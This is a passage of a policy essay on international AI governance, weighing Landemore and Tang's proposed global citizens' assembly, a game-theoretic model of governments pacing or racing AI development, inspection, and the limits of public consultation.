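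De Mooij concludes that the Dialogue's first cycle set up a universal process, tested its format and found areas of broad agreement. Its main weakness, he says, is that including every country gives it legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. He had advised the co-chairs on the design in January, so he may be inclined to see the result favourably, but a supporter would have no reason to invent this criticism.

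The organisers of the Citizens' Track apply a stricter standard. They want officials to consider the results of deliberation at the proposed docking points. A portal that accepts 1,532 documents does not meet this standard, because nobody has to discuss any particular document.

The second Dialogue offers a better opportunity, since governments have to agree on "common understandings" for the September 2027 review. The co-chairs could publish a draft of these, invite comments, and publish the revised text with the reference numbers of the submissions that prompted each change. Australia's interim response shows that officials can answer individual submissions by name. The co-chairs would also have to record the comments that governments rejected, or the published record would show only the easy cases, in which governments accepted a comment.

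### Landemore and Tang's argument

Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, hope the public will do more than comment on a text. They think their proposed world assembly could help rival countries and companies slow AI development together.

Landemore and Tang describe a race among American companies within a larger race between the United States and China. The companies and American officials resist binding rules mainly by arguing that China would win if America slowed down. If the international race ended, that argument would lose its force, and domestic rules would be easier to pass.

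*There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) begins its case for international cooperation with the weakness of voluntary pledges. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but a company that stops alone has no assurance that its rivals will stop too.

Landemore and Tang think this is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is what many people would call it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter goes after the hare only for fear that somebody else will do so first. The stag stands for a shared slowdown that leaves time to make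 AI safe, and the hare stands for the lead that one country or company could gain by racing.

Suppose each of two governments can either pace, by holding its companies to an agreed wait, or race. The table uses made-up numbers to illustrate how much each outcome is worth to the government choosing.

| | The other paces | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the other government paces, pacing is worth 4 and racing 3. If the other races, racing is worth 2 and pacing nothing. The choice therefore depends on p, the probability that the other side will pace:

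value of pacing = 4p

value of racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Pacing is worth more than racing when 4p is greater than 2 + p, or when p, a government's estimate of the chance that the other will pace, is above two-thirds. If each government puts that chance at 60 per cent, pacing is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race, although both would prefer a shared slowdown. At 80 per cent, pacing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. Landemore and Tang want an "assurance mechanism" meant to raise this estimate by letting each side see that the other is keeping to the agreement, without a world government to enforce it.

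The argument depends heavily on how much a lone racer gains. If that value rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for every p. Each government would then race even if it were certain that the other would pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance alone would not change either government's choice. One government with these payoffs is enough to ruin the agreement, because the other can predict that it will race.

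Landemore and Tang consider a temporary lead worth less than a shared slowdown because it might ruin everyone, including the leader. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, or who expects the first country with superhuman AI to dominate the others permanently, would value the lead much more. The US and Chinese governments' public statements are discouraging. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed the industry's warnings as exaggerated. China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly in response to Amodei's call to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. But a government that secretly preferred a shared slowdown might make the same statements if it expected the other to cheat, so they don't reveal how either government values these outcomes.

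A lead can also make it safer for a country to pace alone, an advantage that the country behind doesn't have. Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, Eunews reports. A country that is six months ahead could delay by six weeks and still be ahead, so the value of pacing alone would be more than zero. If that value were 1 and the other numbers in the table stayed the same, a government would need to be only 50 per cent confident that the other side would pace too. A short wait could therefore begin with less trust than a long one.

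### What an assembly could add to inspection

Inspectors can change the payoffs as well as each side's confidence. Take the harder case, in which a lone racer gains 5. Suppose inspectors have an even chance of catching a government that breaks the agreement, early enough for the other to resume racing straight away. Both then end up with 2. On average, the cheat gets 3.5 instead of 5, and the side that kept its word gets 1 instead of nothing:

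value of pacing = 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

value of racing = 3.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 1.5p

Inspection with a quick response has turned a prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt, so pacing is again the better choice when p is above two-thirds. An assembly cannot do the inspection, because 100 people chosen by lottery cannot find a hidden training run.

Landemore and Tang nevertheless think inspection is not enough, and they want an independent assembly to act as a witness alongside the inspectors. The companies would hire the evaluators and set the thresholds for judging risk, so a rival government has little reason to believe the results.

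An assembly could help most with setting the thresholds, because how much risk to accept is a question of values. If the companies set the acceptable level, their rivals will suspect them of choosing a convenient figure. A figure from an assembly that included both Americans and Chinese would at least not belong to either side. Members could also decide which kinds of AI to slow. *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (Tang, 2026) recommends continuing to accelerate safe uses such as translation, and moving computing power to them from systems that nobody understands.

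Members could also agree in advance on what happens if inspectors find a violation, and review afterwards whether everyone followed those rules. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests both tasks, among others, for citizens. The assembly would have to rely on technical evidence it could not check itself, so the public would need to trust the inspectors as well as the assembly.

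It is less clear that an assembly would lead either government to expect more restraint from the other. If Chinese and American members both favoured a wait with inspections, Washington would learn that some Chinese citizens want one, but not what the Chinese government intends. An assembly could have more effect where a government fears its own voters, because breaking a popular agreement would lose it support and so reduce its gain from racing. That would put more pressure on Washington than on Beijing, and American officials might see the imbalance as a reason to refuse.

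The Business Times' *Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?* also calls for mutually trusted ways to verify an agreement, but proposes Singapore as the convener and a place to test those methods. The proposal does not require an assembly. Inspectors approved by both governments might be enough to start a short wait. The case for adding citizens is stronger for a long wait, which would burden people everywhere and give companies more time to argue for ending it.

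### No power over states or companies

No global assembly can order the United States, China or Anthropic to do anything. One Project's *How to Make AI* calls for assemblies with authority to set binding goals, and credits Ireland's assemblies with breaking political deadlocks over same-sex marriage and abortion. But those assemblies advised a parliament that could call a referendum, and Irish voters then changed the constitution. A global assembly on AI would have no world parliament to advise.

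Even in a democracy, public opinion may not be enough to get a law passed. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin points out that most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, yet a strong law would be hard to pass even after the Democrats' large victory in the November 2026 elections. They will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 and 290 votes, so supporters would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives.

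Governments can use their own spending to encourage companies to follow the result. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans, chosen at random, who would serve for two years after three months of training. The council would select three constitutions for AI models from proposals by companies, researchers and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A company could ignore all three, but it would then be ineligible for federal contracts that require one of them. Frazier expects few companies to refuse all three.

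The same method could apply to the pace of AI development if a government bought AI only from companies that observed a waiting period. This would influence companies that want government business, without a law binding the whole industry. But a government would have to be willing to set the condition, and foreign companies that sell nothing to that government could carry on as before.

A world assembly would depend on similar help. Several middle-sized countries could promise in advance to buy only from companies that met the assembly's conditions, or to propose those conditions at the UN. These promises would not force a superpower to slow down, but they would give the assembly's recommendations a definite route to people with some power.

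### Consultation as decoration

Officials sometimes consult the public about a decision they have already made, so they can claim support for it. The Canadian organisations that boycotted their government's 30-day consultation suspected this. Two essays in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* draw on experience under the Obama administration and in Singapore. They warn that online platforms can attract participation without giving people real influence, unless the platform is well designed and an institution commits to the result.

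Consultations held only for show waste a lot of effort. If each of the 1,532 submissions to the UN took ten hours to write, respondents spent more than 15,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. A small organisation that receives no answer may not write again, and the next consultation will then draw responses from a narrower group.

Outsiders can look for warning signs before they take part. The convener should be able to say which decision is still open, which official will make it, when the reply is due, and what answer would change its plans. A ministry consulting on when companies may start training their next model fails this test if it has already promised those companies that there will be no delay.

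Supporters of consultation reply that even a cynical one creates a public record that campaigners can quote and a later government can use. This happened to some extent in Canada, where critics could check the official summary against the published answers. The argument is much weaker if the convener keeps the answers secret or controls which ones people see. Boycotting a consultation also leaves the record to those who take part. Organisations could instead submit a short answer that includes their objections to the process, and ask for a reply to those too.

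### Who controls the assembly

A convener can influence an assembly by setting the question, choosing the experts and writing the reply afterwards. AI companies have an obvious interest in all three, so Landemore wants the UN to convene the final stage of a global consultation. But the UN answers to its member states, and the two that matter most to the pace of AI development are among the most powerful.

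This leaves Landemore and Tang with a difficult choice about whether governments should help set up the assembly. Governments that have no part in it can ignore it as a private event, but an assembly they set up is not fully independent of them. Parties to an international arbitration often deal with a similar problem by each appointing one arbitrator and having those two choose a third. The American and Chinese governments could choose the assembly's expert witnesses in the same way, while a separate body ran the lottery and wrote the question. Neither government would control the assembly, though either could still withdraw if it disliked the likely result.

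The lottery does not rule out this kind of influence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* calls small panels chosen by lottery "lossy representations" of the public, borrowing a term for compressed files that leave out some of the original data. Whoever writes the quotas has some say over which parts of the public the panel leaves out. A government that disliked the result could always point to a group with too few members, so organisers need both governments to accept the selection rules before the draw.

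### People who cannot speak freely

Landemore and Tang's assembly needs credible members from China and other countries where criticising the government can be dangerous. Fair Observer's *The Luxury of Discussion* quotes the technology researcher Stephanie Hare, who said on the BBC that liberal democracies have the "luxury" of discussing AI while authoritarian countries simply build it. The column replies that this luxury is worth little when AI companies have billions to spend on getting their way. Both may be right, but people who can argue about AI without getting their way are still safer than people who cannot argue about it at all.

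If Chinese members all support their government's position, American officials will assume that they had no choice. If they criticise it, they may put themselves in danger. Chinese officials could also suspect that American members were repeating what American companies wanted them to think. Secret votes and results published by region would give individuals some protection, but a government could still decide who is allowed to attend.

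Survey researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people hold a sensitive opinion. They divide people into two groups at random. One group reads four harmless statements, and the other reads the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "My country should slow down AI development even if others do not". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers can't tell which statements a person agrees with unless that person agrees with all of them or none.

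The protection makes the result less precise. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error would typically be about 9 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question to 1,000 people. The method also needs a government that allows the survey, and it produces a percentage without any reasons. An assembly could compare the result with what its own members say. If a third of the people in a country privately favour a slowdown and none of the members from that country mentions one, the organisers should not report that country as opposed.
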